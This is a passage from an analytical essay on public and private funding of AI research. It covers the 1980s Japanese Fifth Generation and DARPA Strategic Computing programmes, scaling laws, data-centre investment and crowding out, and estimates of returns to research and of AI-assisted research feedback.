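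Funding several teams for each component makes success much more likely. With four teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, and the chance of getting all three components rises to about 11%. These figures assume that the teams succeed or fail independently. If all four use the same approach and it is wrong, they will probably all fail, and the extra funding will have done very little to reduce the risk.

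ICOT took this risk to an extreme. Its processors, operating system and applications all depended on logic programming. When Prolog caused difficulties, ICOT moved to another logic language and never seriously considered abandoning logic programming. A favourable *Evaluation Report* by a foreign researcher praised the use of a single language, KL1, for designing both hardware and software, which it considered a first. Concentrating on one approach does let everyone use everyone else's work, and 100 engineers divided among five approaches might not have finished anything. But a customer who didn't want logic programming had no use for the rest of the system.

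DARPA spread its money more widely, and the land vehicle shows why this was useful. In 1985 Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI projects, wanted to see what a university could do "with a lot less money" than Martin Marietta. DARPA set aside $1.2 million for Carnegie Mellon University to build its first two NavLab vehicles. The researchers had fewer demonstrations to prepare, so they could try methods that were still slow or unproven. One of their students, Dean Pomerleau, published a system in 1988 that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It used a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. Much larger networks of this general kind later became the basis of modern AI. In 1995 a NavLab using one of Pomerleau's later systems drove from Washington to San Diego, steering itself 98% of the way.

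This was an unplanned result of a programme organised mainly around expert systems. It supports spending on several approaches at once. It also counts against the claim that the money was wasted because no good method for driving existed in 1983, since some of the money helped people find one.

### What the programmes left behind

Supporters of the Japanese project say critics have judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI meant to fund basic research that would benefit the international community, and did so, and that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), also sympathetic to the project, says MITI started it to boost Japan's computer industry. The planning discussions that Kahaner describes do include a shift from catching up with foreign technology towards contributing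 to science, so MITI probably wanted both. The defence fairly answers complaints about poor sales, but the project also promised technology for practical "knowledge processing", and it is reasonable to ask how many people could use what it built.

Official assessments of the Fifth Generation project varied in confidence. Yamadori wrote that it had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent", while ICOT claimed to have proved that it had established the basic technologies for large parallel knowledge-processing systems. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven credits the project with persuading Japanese companies to take software seriously, and says they then overtook their European competitors and gained on the Americans. He was not a detached judge, having worked briefly at ICOT. Roland and Shiman say instead that the American lead over Japan in AI and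 software engineering grew during the decade.

Tick had also worked there, but his defence is more convincing because he concedes that the hardware was weak and claims less. He saw engineers from rival companies working together, using email and publishing internationally when this was uncommon in Japanese industry. An unusually high proportion of them earned doctorates, and several became professors. It is unclear whether this required a project costing $417 million, or about $4 million for each of its 100 engineers. Tick doubted that every generation would need such a project. He recommended a permanent research institute, which could train people without having to produce advanced technology by a deadline.

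Some of the technical ideas have also lasted. *GLP* (2026), which presents a new logic programming language for AI, cites Ueda's work from the 1980s. The citation is evidence of continuing interest among specialists, but it gives little indication of how much the public gained.

DARPA's clearest success was MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured. It put designs from many researchers on one silicon wafer so they could share the cost of a production run. But Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began, so only the later support counts as an effect of the programme.

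DARPA also spent more than $15 million on equipment for researchers, with much less lasting value. The AI researchers asked for computers designed to run LISP, then their favourite programming language. DARPA negotiated discounts of 35–45% on these machines, which normally cost $50,000 to $100,000. The Good Science Project recounts that by 1986 most of the researchers preferred general-purpose workstations, which could also run LISP and cost a third or a quarter as much. The special machines did let people start work sooner. But DARPA had made the same mistake as ICOT, on a smaller scale, by investing in special hardware, even though it was also paying for some of the advances that made such hardware obsolete.

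Other research, on speech recognition and on understanding ordinary language, met or exceeded its goals. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that DARPA software for planning military transport saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. Checking that claim would require knowing what the same operation would have cost without the software. Roland and Shiman harshly criticize the programme's failure to deliver machine intelligence, but they think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme.

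In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), John Alic argues that calling Strategic Computing a failure would be misleading. Its goals changed repeatedly, and nobody can say what would have happened if DARPA had kept to the original plan. He also points out that ARPANET, DARPA's early computer network, and its successors grew slowly for three decades before the internet became widely known. This is a good reason not to judge research too early, but not to postpone judgement forever, since almost any disappointing project might turn out to be useful one day.

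### The comparison with the World Wide Web

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a review of Roland and Shiman's book for Times Higher Education, computing professor Jonathan Bowen observes that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web "with virtually no financial support". He wonders what would have happened if DARPA had funded research on networks instead, which is a question about opportunity cost.

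This comparison proves little, though, because Bowen chose the Web knowing that it had succeeded. Thousands of other people were working on cheap ideas in the 1980s, and most of those ideas failed. It would be fairer to compare DARPA's billion dollars with the average result of all such projects, or with what a sensible person could have expected from them in 1983. The Web was also cheap only because other people had already paid for the internet it runs on, and DARPA had funded much of the early research. And if Berners-Lee needed almost no money, more money may not have produced the Web any sooner.

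Bowen's question relies partly on hindsight, though DARPA's own experts could see the alternative at the time. Kahn, who had helped invent the internet's basic protocols, regarded networking as central to his plan, but one of his colleagues chose to keep it out of the programme. The size of the loss depends on what extra funding would have added to the networking research that DARPA and others were already supporting.

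### Money before a method

Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo programme. Engineers could plan a moon landing because all the components were available or within reach, and extra money could speed up any that fell behind. DARPA's managers were relying on components that nobody had invented yet. In both Japan and the United States, money worked fairly reliably where people already had a usable method, as with MOSIS, naval planning and the construction of parallel processors. Where they had none, as with general vision or reasoning, it mostly produced prototypes and a clearer idea of what was wrong with them. That knowledge has some value, but a funder can often get it from a small experiment before committing to a large system.

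Two cases cannot show that this is a general rule. People remember these programmes partly because they disappointed, so the two are not a fair sample of government research. They also weren't independent, since the American programme was partly a response to the Japanese one and both drew on the same generation's ideas about rules and inference. DARPA tried at least eight ways of organising the work, and Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, so poor management may explain some of the American failure. The programmes may also have been too small, or too early for the computers available. Before adjusting for inflation, their combined cost over a decade was about one five-hundredth of what four American companies plan to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

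## The growth of spending on large AI models

DARPA and MITI paid for research before anyone had a workable method of building intelligent machines. Companies that develop large language models now have one. They train a neural network to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and its predictions improve in a regular way with more compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. This lets a company estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it, which nobody could do in the 1980s, but it also implies that each further improvement costs much more than the last.

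### How error falls with compute

A simple scaling law is

error = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the compute used in training, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read. The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, calculates the error from the size of the model and the amount of text in its training.

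At about the end of 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example in *Scaling AI*. With a computing budget of $10 million, about 65% of the programs that a model wrote passed their tests. A budget of $100 million raised the pass rate to about 75%, and the predictions for $1 billion and $1 trillion were only 80% and 90%. The formula comes close to these figures if E is zero and α is 0.109:

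| Computing budget | Failure rate from the formula | Failure rate from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 35% | 35% |
| $100 million | 27% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 21% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 17% | |
| $100 billion | 13% | |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 10% |

Each tenfold increase in spending removes about 22% of the remaining failures. The first such increase costs $90 million and lowers the failure rate by about 8 percentage points, while the last costs $900 billion and lowers it by less than 3. To halve the failure rate, the company needs nearly 600 times its present budget, whatever that budget is.

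### What tenfold compute buys

A single test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, explains that the index uses item-response theory. This statistical method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, a later model.

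Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that

index score = constant + 6.5 × ln C.

Using ten times as much compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, while doubling it adds 4.5. A 15-point gain is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and roughly what the best models have recently gained in a year.

The estimate assumes that the slope will stay the same for training runs larger than any so far. The relationship has been close to a straight line over a very wide range of compute, but few figures have been published for models released since 2024. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so comparing models can overstate the effect of compute. The index also uses each model's best score at any setting, including settings that allow more computing time per answer, so some of the gain may come from compute used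 after training.

The slope can be checked roughly against actual progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, they add another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points is a little above the 14 to 15 that Epoch AI has measured. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, puts the median saving from algorithms at about tenfold a year, which would add 15 points. Compute and algorithms together would then add at least 24 points a year, so at least one of these figures must be too high. It is most likely the tenfold estimate, because that is the middle of a range from twofold to 400-fold and the researchers consider their method of estimating it quite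 unreliable.

The steady rise of such scores, which people sometimes cite as evidence against diminishing returns, is compatible with them if spending keeps multiplying. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, a company multiplies the budget by ten every year, and chip prices and algorithms don't change. The score rises by 15 points each year. The first 15 points cost an extra $900 million and the next 15 cost an extra $9 billion. If the company then holds its budget constant, the score stops rising, even though its researchers are as competent as before. In practice chips and algorithms also improve, so spending doesn't have to grow this fast, and progress wouldn't stop completely if the budget stayed constant.

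Whether returns diminish depends partly on the unit of measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human expert time) that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. Ten times as much compute therefore went with tasks about ten times as long, partly because some of the compute was used for experiments that improved the algorithms. If customers would pay much more for a system that can work alone for a month than for one that can work alone for a day, a company may reasonably keep multiplying its spending despite disappointing gains in test scores.

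### Spending and training compute since 2024

Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and they plan to spend nearly three times the 2024 total over the whole year. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, summarising a paper by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, covers a slightly larger group, the five biggest operators of data centres, which spent about $380 billion in 2025. The Wachters estimate $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027.

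These totals are an imperfect measure of spending on AI because they include equipment for other purposes and leave out some of the data centres that the companies rent (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

The cost of a single training run has risen from a much lower base. Wells (2026) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at more than $4.6 million and that of GPT-4 in 2023 at an estimated $63 million in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. The cost therefore grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. Compute grew faster than cost because chips improved.

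The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the largest training runs still grow four- or fivefold a year, they must be using a larger share of all chips or running for longer. A company can keep this up for a while, especially if it moves chips from experiments to final training runs, which used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Eventually, the number of chips in existence will limit how fast training runs can grow.

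### An early forecast of slower investment

In 2023, CSET saw possible early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for ever-larger models, but investment then grew far more than these signs suggested. The compute used in the largest training runs had seemed to be growing more slowly, and many users were downloading medium-sized models even when larger ones were free.

CSET had added two qualifications that turned out to be important: small improvements in performance might still justify the rising costs, and users had already beaten the pass rates on the curve by applying existing models more inventively. A scaling law describes what happens when a company enlarges a model and changes little else, but companies also kept finding better ways to train and use their models. It also doesn't cover the profit from serving more customers. A second data centre can serve as many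 people as the first, so a company with a popular product may want both even if a larger model would be hardly any better.

CSET may still have been right about the training runs. Capital spending could triple while the largest runs grew more slowly than before, if most of the new chips were used to serve customers or run experiments. Outsiders can't tell, because so few companies disclose their training compute.

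The size of the investment doesn't prove that it will pay off. The Wachters calculate that if the companies' spending is rational, they must expect the AI sector's productivity to rise by about 170%. Windfall Trust notes that this is an overestimate if the companies are spending too much in a race for dominance. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, thinks that sustaining such investment would require about $2 trillion in revenue for the major AI companies by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. Shareholders have doubts too. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

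### When extra money buys no extra compute

A company that doubles its budget will get twice as many chips only if suppliers can provide them at the same price. If chip production is fixed for the year, doubling everyone's budget only doubles the price or makes buyers wait. GATE's formula for the cost of expanding quickly is meant to represent this problem, and there is now direct evidence of it.

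Memory is one of the tightest constraints. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough to keep them busy, and Soto and colleagues say it increasingly limits what companies can build. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and they dominate production of the high-bandwidth type. Wells reports that consumer memory prices rose by more than 170% in a year as AI companies outbid other customers. If memory made up a quarter of a server's cost, a 170% rise in its price would make the server about 43% more expensive, and a budget that once bought 100 servers would buy about 70. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but that takes years.

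Electricity, buildings and opposition from nearby residents can cause similar delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared with a single year's spending but could grow. The economists and investors CBS News consulted expect the Democrats' gains in the 2026 midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. Goldman Sachs sees only limited risks to AI investment, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*.

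Companies try to secure supplies by signing contracts years ahead. Google, for example, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Such commitments can persuade a supplier to build a new factory. But while supply is short, the chips one company secures come largely at the expense of other buyers, and the same is true when a government buys chips for its own researchers. The government can speed up its own projects without increasing the world's supply of compute, because the chips would otherwise have gone to another laboratory or into phones.

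### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues have tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. Their model has two steps. First, a model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

This has the same form as GATE's software equation, with experimental compute in place of spending and β in place of φ. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

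growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, by making training runs smaller than they would have been and by reducing the number of experiments. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

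To test whether γ is constant, the researchers looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened for the largest models. When the researchers adjusted for larger Llama models not being trained on correspondingly more text, some of the flattening disappeared and the single slope accounted for 95% of the variation. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remained.

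They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

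These dates are already doubtful. METR has since measured a doubling time of about three months for the period after 2024, compared with seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, something else is contributing to progress. The model excludes this possibility, including AI that speeds up its own development without more chips, because it treats compute as the only input to research on algorithms. Where human or AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, a compute slowdown will cause shorter delays than the model predicts.

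It could also cause longer ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is proportional to compute (C) times algorithmic efficiency (A) while A is smaller than C, and to C² once A is larger. Better algorithms then stop helping until the company has more compute.

Under the same model, if OpenAI's compute doubles every seven months, having twice as much at every date would let the company reach each milestone roughly seven months sooner, an advancement in Ord's sense. The four technology companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 1% of world consumption. In the earlier break-even example, bringing a tenfold rise in consumption forward by six months justified giving up as much as 11% of consumption for ten years. Doubling AI spending looks cheap by comparison,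 if the benefits are that large and suppliers can meet the demand.

But the companies must keep doubling their spending every year. If they did so for five more years, doubling it again would take about 30% of today's world consumption. Spending could keep growing at that rate for much longer only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster. Otherwise, the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe must eventually come, and extra spending now may only bring it sooner.

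### What AI spending displaces

The evidence of displacement is clearest for memory chips, where AI companies are outbidding the makers of cars, phones and computers. Wells reports that Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, plans to leave the consumer memory business to supply bigger and faster-growing customers. Consumers therefore pay more for laptops or don't buy them.

The evidence on electricity is weaker. Data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, but many of them were running ordinary websites and office software. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone else used less. A factory that cancelled an expansion because it couldn't get a power connection would be an example of displacement, but measuring the total effect would require knowing how many factories had done so.

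The largest claim is that AI spending reduces investment in the rest of the economy. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI companies are driving up interest rates, so that other businesses can't afford to borrow. His argument depends on the economy being near full employment, as he believes the American economy is. In a slump, extra spending can put unemployed people to work and encourage other companies to invest. He also explains why AI companies keep borrowing when others stop: interest matters less for equipment that wears out quickly. Google expects its servers to last six years, while a building may have to earn back its cost over 40.

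Krugman finds that American investment in information technology has risen as a share of the economy since the beginning of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, mainly because a lot of money came in from abroad, but he finds no sign of a similar inflow this time. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, find a similar division among publicly traded American companies. All the growth in these companies' capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

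Neither comparison can establish that AI caused the decline elsewhere. For example, companies may have built fewer offices because more people worked from home. Naked Science's *Лауреат Нобелевской премии по экономике выяснил, что бум нейросетей ворует инвестиции*, a Russian article about Krugman's argument, reports that construction unrelated to AI fell by $120 billion while AI construction rose by only $51 billion. The article's dates are uncertain, but if the amounts are right, data-centre construction can't have displaced other construction dollar for dollar. Spending on chips might account for the difference, as Krugman would argue, or much of the fall might have happened anyway. The article also notes that China has an AI boom without an obvious decline in its other industries. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *US AI boom raises crowding out fears* fairly describes the American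 pattern as "consistent with crowding out".

AI companies have also taken researchers from universities. According to Wells's summary of *The Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found that young AI researchers at leading universities had been moving to companies over the previous decade, and that their exploratory research became less novel and influential afterwards. This movement is fairly easy to measure, but the loss to society is harder to judge because companies keep much of their best work secret, so studies of published papers don't count it. Some of the researchers might also have changed direction if they had stayed.

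The claim that AI is taking money from other sciences is only conjecture. Technology companies' capital spending doesn't come out of public research budgets, so any effect would have to be indirect. The spending could raise interest rates and leave governments with less for research, or funding agencies could favour projects that mention AI. If a cancer laboratory lost a grant for either reason, the loss would be a cost of the boom, but it wouldn't appear in the technology companies' accounts.

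The evidence is better on what the companies would otherwise have done with the money. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish financial site hisse.net, reports that the four companies' capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $239 billion higher than a year earlier. Their cash from operations rose by $96 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. The extra cash and the money saved on buybacks would together cover about two-thirds of the increase in capital spending. Borrowing could easily cover the rest, since LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the bonds issued by the four companies and Oracle over those nine months at $218 billion.

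The $66 billion would otherwise have been used elsewhere. When a company buys back shares, the sellers can spend the money or invest it, so stopping the purchases may have reduced both consumption and other investment. If a company keeps its cash in a bank or in government bonds, the bank or the government can use it. The investments that AI replaced may not have been good ones, though. Krugman himself mentions the $80 billion that Meta spent on the "metaverse", a virtual world that it has largely abandoned, and without the AI boom Meta might have funded another such project.

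Americans as a whole have not obviously consumed less to pay for AI, either. CBS News reports that wealthier households have spent more as AI has raised the value of their shares. This is the opposite of delayed consumption, and it gives Krugman's argument some indirect support. If consumption and AI investment both rise in an economy with few idle workers, the resources have to come from higher output, from abroad or from other investment. Most of the computer equipment comes from abroad. But without an inflow of foreign money like that of the 1990s, Americans have to pay for it by exporting more or by buying fewer other imports, including machinery for other industries.

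## Research effort inside AI companies

Scaling laws don't predict how many better methods a company would find if it hired twice as many researchers or gave them twice as many chips for experiments. To estimate that, economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, after noticing that the United States was doing far more research than before but its economy wasn't growing any faster.

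### The Jones model

In the Jones model, the rate of discovery depends on how much research people do and on how many ideas they have already found. For AI, one can write it as

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. GATE's software equation has the same form, with spending in place of effort.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If several teams are likely to try the same trick, λ is lower, and at λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which is an easy improvement but works only once.

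If β were zero, a team of constant size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, the same team's percentage gain shrinks each year. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next so much easier that the team's percentage gain would grow each year, but Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms have not found this.

With a positive β, steady progress therefore takes more and more effort. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that

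growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β.

This ratio is the return to research. Economists can estimate it from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

### Other industries

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research had become less productive in every area they studied. Chipmakers have long doubled the density of computer chips about every two years, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

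Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers. For the whole American economy, they calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not look like more research. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated that research productivity fell about 6.8% a year for chips and 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

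Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s while productivity growth fell somewhat, so each researcher contributed about one forty-first as much growth as before. These figures count against the objection that research could become less productive within every industry and stay equally productive overall. That objection assumes that progress comes mainly from new kinds of product, so that by the time engineers run out of ways to improve the steam engine, somebody has invented the electric motor.

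However, research can have a high return even when its productivity is falling. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, a return of about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. In AI, if effort triples every year and efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate, research productivity falls by two-thirds every year, mostly because the companies are expanding so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the steep fall in chip research productivity may also have come from a rapid expansion of research. For someone deciding whether to fund more research, the return is more useful than research productivity.

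### The return to research in AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return for AI in four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so its growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10.
2. Research effort combines people, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that help with research (inference compute). Its growth rate is the average of the three growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending.
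3. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The economists take both as roughly a tripling and leave out inference compute, which was probably small until companies began using AI agents to write code.
4. Effort has therefore also grown at about ln 3, and the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

The weights in the second step assume that companies spend sensibly. If another dollar spent on chips helped more than another dollar spent on salaries, a company would buy more chips until the advantage disappeared. An input that makes up a third of the budget then has an elasticity of about one-third.

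The least certain figure is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The tripling comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress, especially for small models. Estimates that also include later stages of training are higher: Whitfill and colleagues put the yearly improvement at 3.5-fold, and Ho has since put it at tenfold. If effort triples each year, these estimates imply very different returns:

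| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 |

The earlier comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index showed that a tenfold improvement is hard to reconcile with the measured rise in AI capability. Even excluding an improvement that large, returns could be above or below 1.

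The figures for effort are weak too. Staff numbers include people who sell products or run offices, and the world's stock of chips is only a proxy for the chips that researchers use. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. Inference compute may no longer be small, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing more than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return has fallen below the estimate. The efficiency figure also predates the surge in coding agents, so the calculation applies to a period when people still did nearly all the research.

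### What doubling the effort buys

Suppose a company's research effort triples every year, and the company then permanently doubles it, so that effort still triples every year but is always twice what it would have been. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually becomes twice what it would have been too. Efficiency then also triples every year, which means it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, so the company ends up about seven and a half months ahead of its old path. This is an advancement in Ord's sense.

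How soon the company gets this lead depends on λ and β separately. If both are 1, efficiency after t years is 2 − 3^(−t) times its old trend. If both are 0.3, the return is still 1 but the lead builds up much more slowly:

| Years after the doubling | Lead in months, λ = β = 1 | Lead in months, λ = β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The eventual lead from permanently doubling research effort equals the time that effort takes to double on its trend, whatever the return to research. If the return were 2.1, doubling the effort would multiply efficiency by about 4.3 instead of 2. But efficiency would then be growing tenfold a year, so a 4.3-fold improvement would again take seven and a half months. Extra research therefore gives a longer lead in a field that is growing slowly. If AI companies' research effort doubled only every two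 years, permanently doubling it would eventually put them two years ahead.

The lead in capability is shorter, because better algorithms are only one source of capability gains. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, like doubling training compute, adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. To get the full seven and a half months, the company would also need larger training runs.

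A company that hires researchers from a rival may advance its own work at the rival's expense, as with scarce chips. Training new researchers adds more to the total research effort, but takes years.

### When people and experiments limit each other

These calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, so they leave out bottlenecks such as a shortage of compute. Adding researchers during such a shortage helps more if careful thought can replace experiments. A good researcher might predict that an experiment will fail and not run it, or learn from a small model what others would need a large one to find out. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and finding this out may require a test that uses a lot of compute.

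Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. Below 1 they are complements, like the tasks in GATE. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

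ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

If companies use much more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. The estimate was 2.58, which means people and compute are good substitutes.

Researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models, in which case a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

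The choice between these estimates matters a lot if AI systems can supply more research labour. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research, and a company gets ten times as much labour but no more compute for experiments. Research effort then rises about 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can hardly show companies replacing experiments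 with people. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is also very different, with experiments using about nine times as much compute as final training runs.

### When AI joins the research

Once AI systems help with research, better algorithms produce better AI, which helps find still better algorithms. Whether progress can then keep accelerating without more staff or chips depends on how much each improvement adds to the research effort.

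Cunningham and colleagues' condition follows a small improvement once around the loop:

1. With a return of 1, a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%.
2. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. If each point makes research e% more productive, those 0.065 points add 0.065 × e% to research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the last step returns more than the 1% that started it. This requires 0.065 × e to exceed 1, so e must be more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models, differ by one index point, so replacing the first with the second would have to raise the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

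The economists roughly estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity from another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. The total increase would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

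Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think employees overestimate how much AI helps them, and they note that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research, roughly the share of researchers' salaries in the cost of developing earlier models, making everyone four times as productive would multiply total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is only 3% per point.

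An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, each of them would have added about 17%, the compounded equivalent of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because a model that can run an experiment helps a researcher much more than one that can only finish a sentence. The threshold is also uncertain. A return to research of 2.1 would lower it to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, while a return of 0.83 would raise it to about 18%.

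Feedback still matters below the threshold. At 9% a point, each 1% improvement in efficiency leads to roughly another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. At 3% a point, the total is only about 1.2%. In both cases, feedback makes outside investment more effective but does not replace it.

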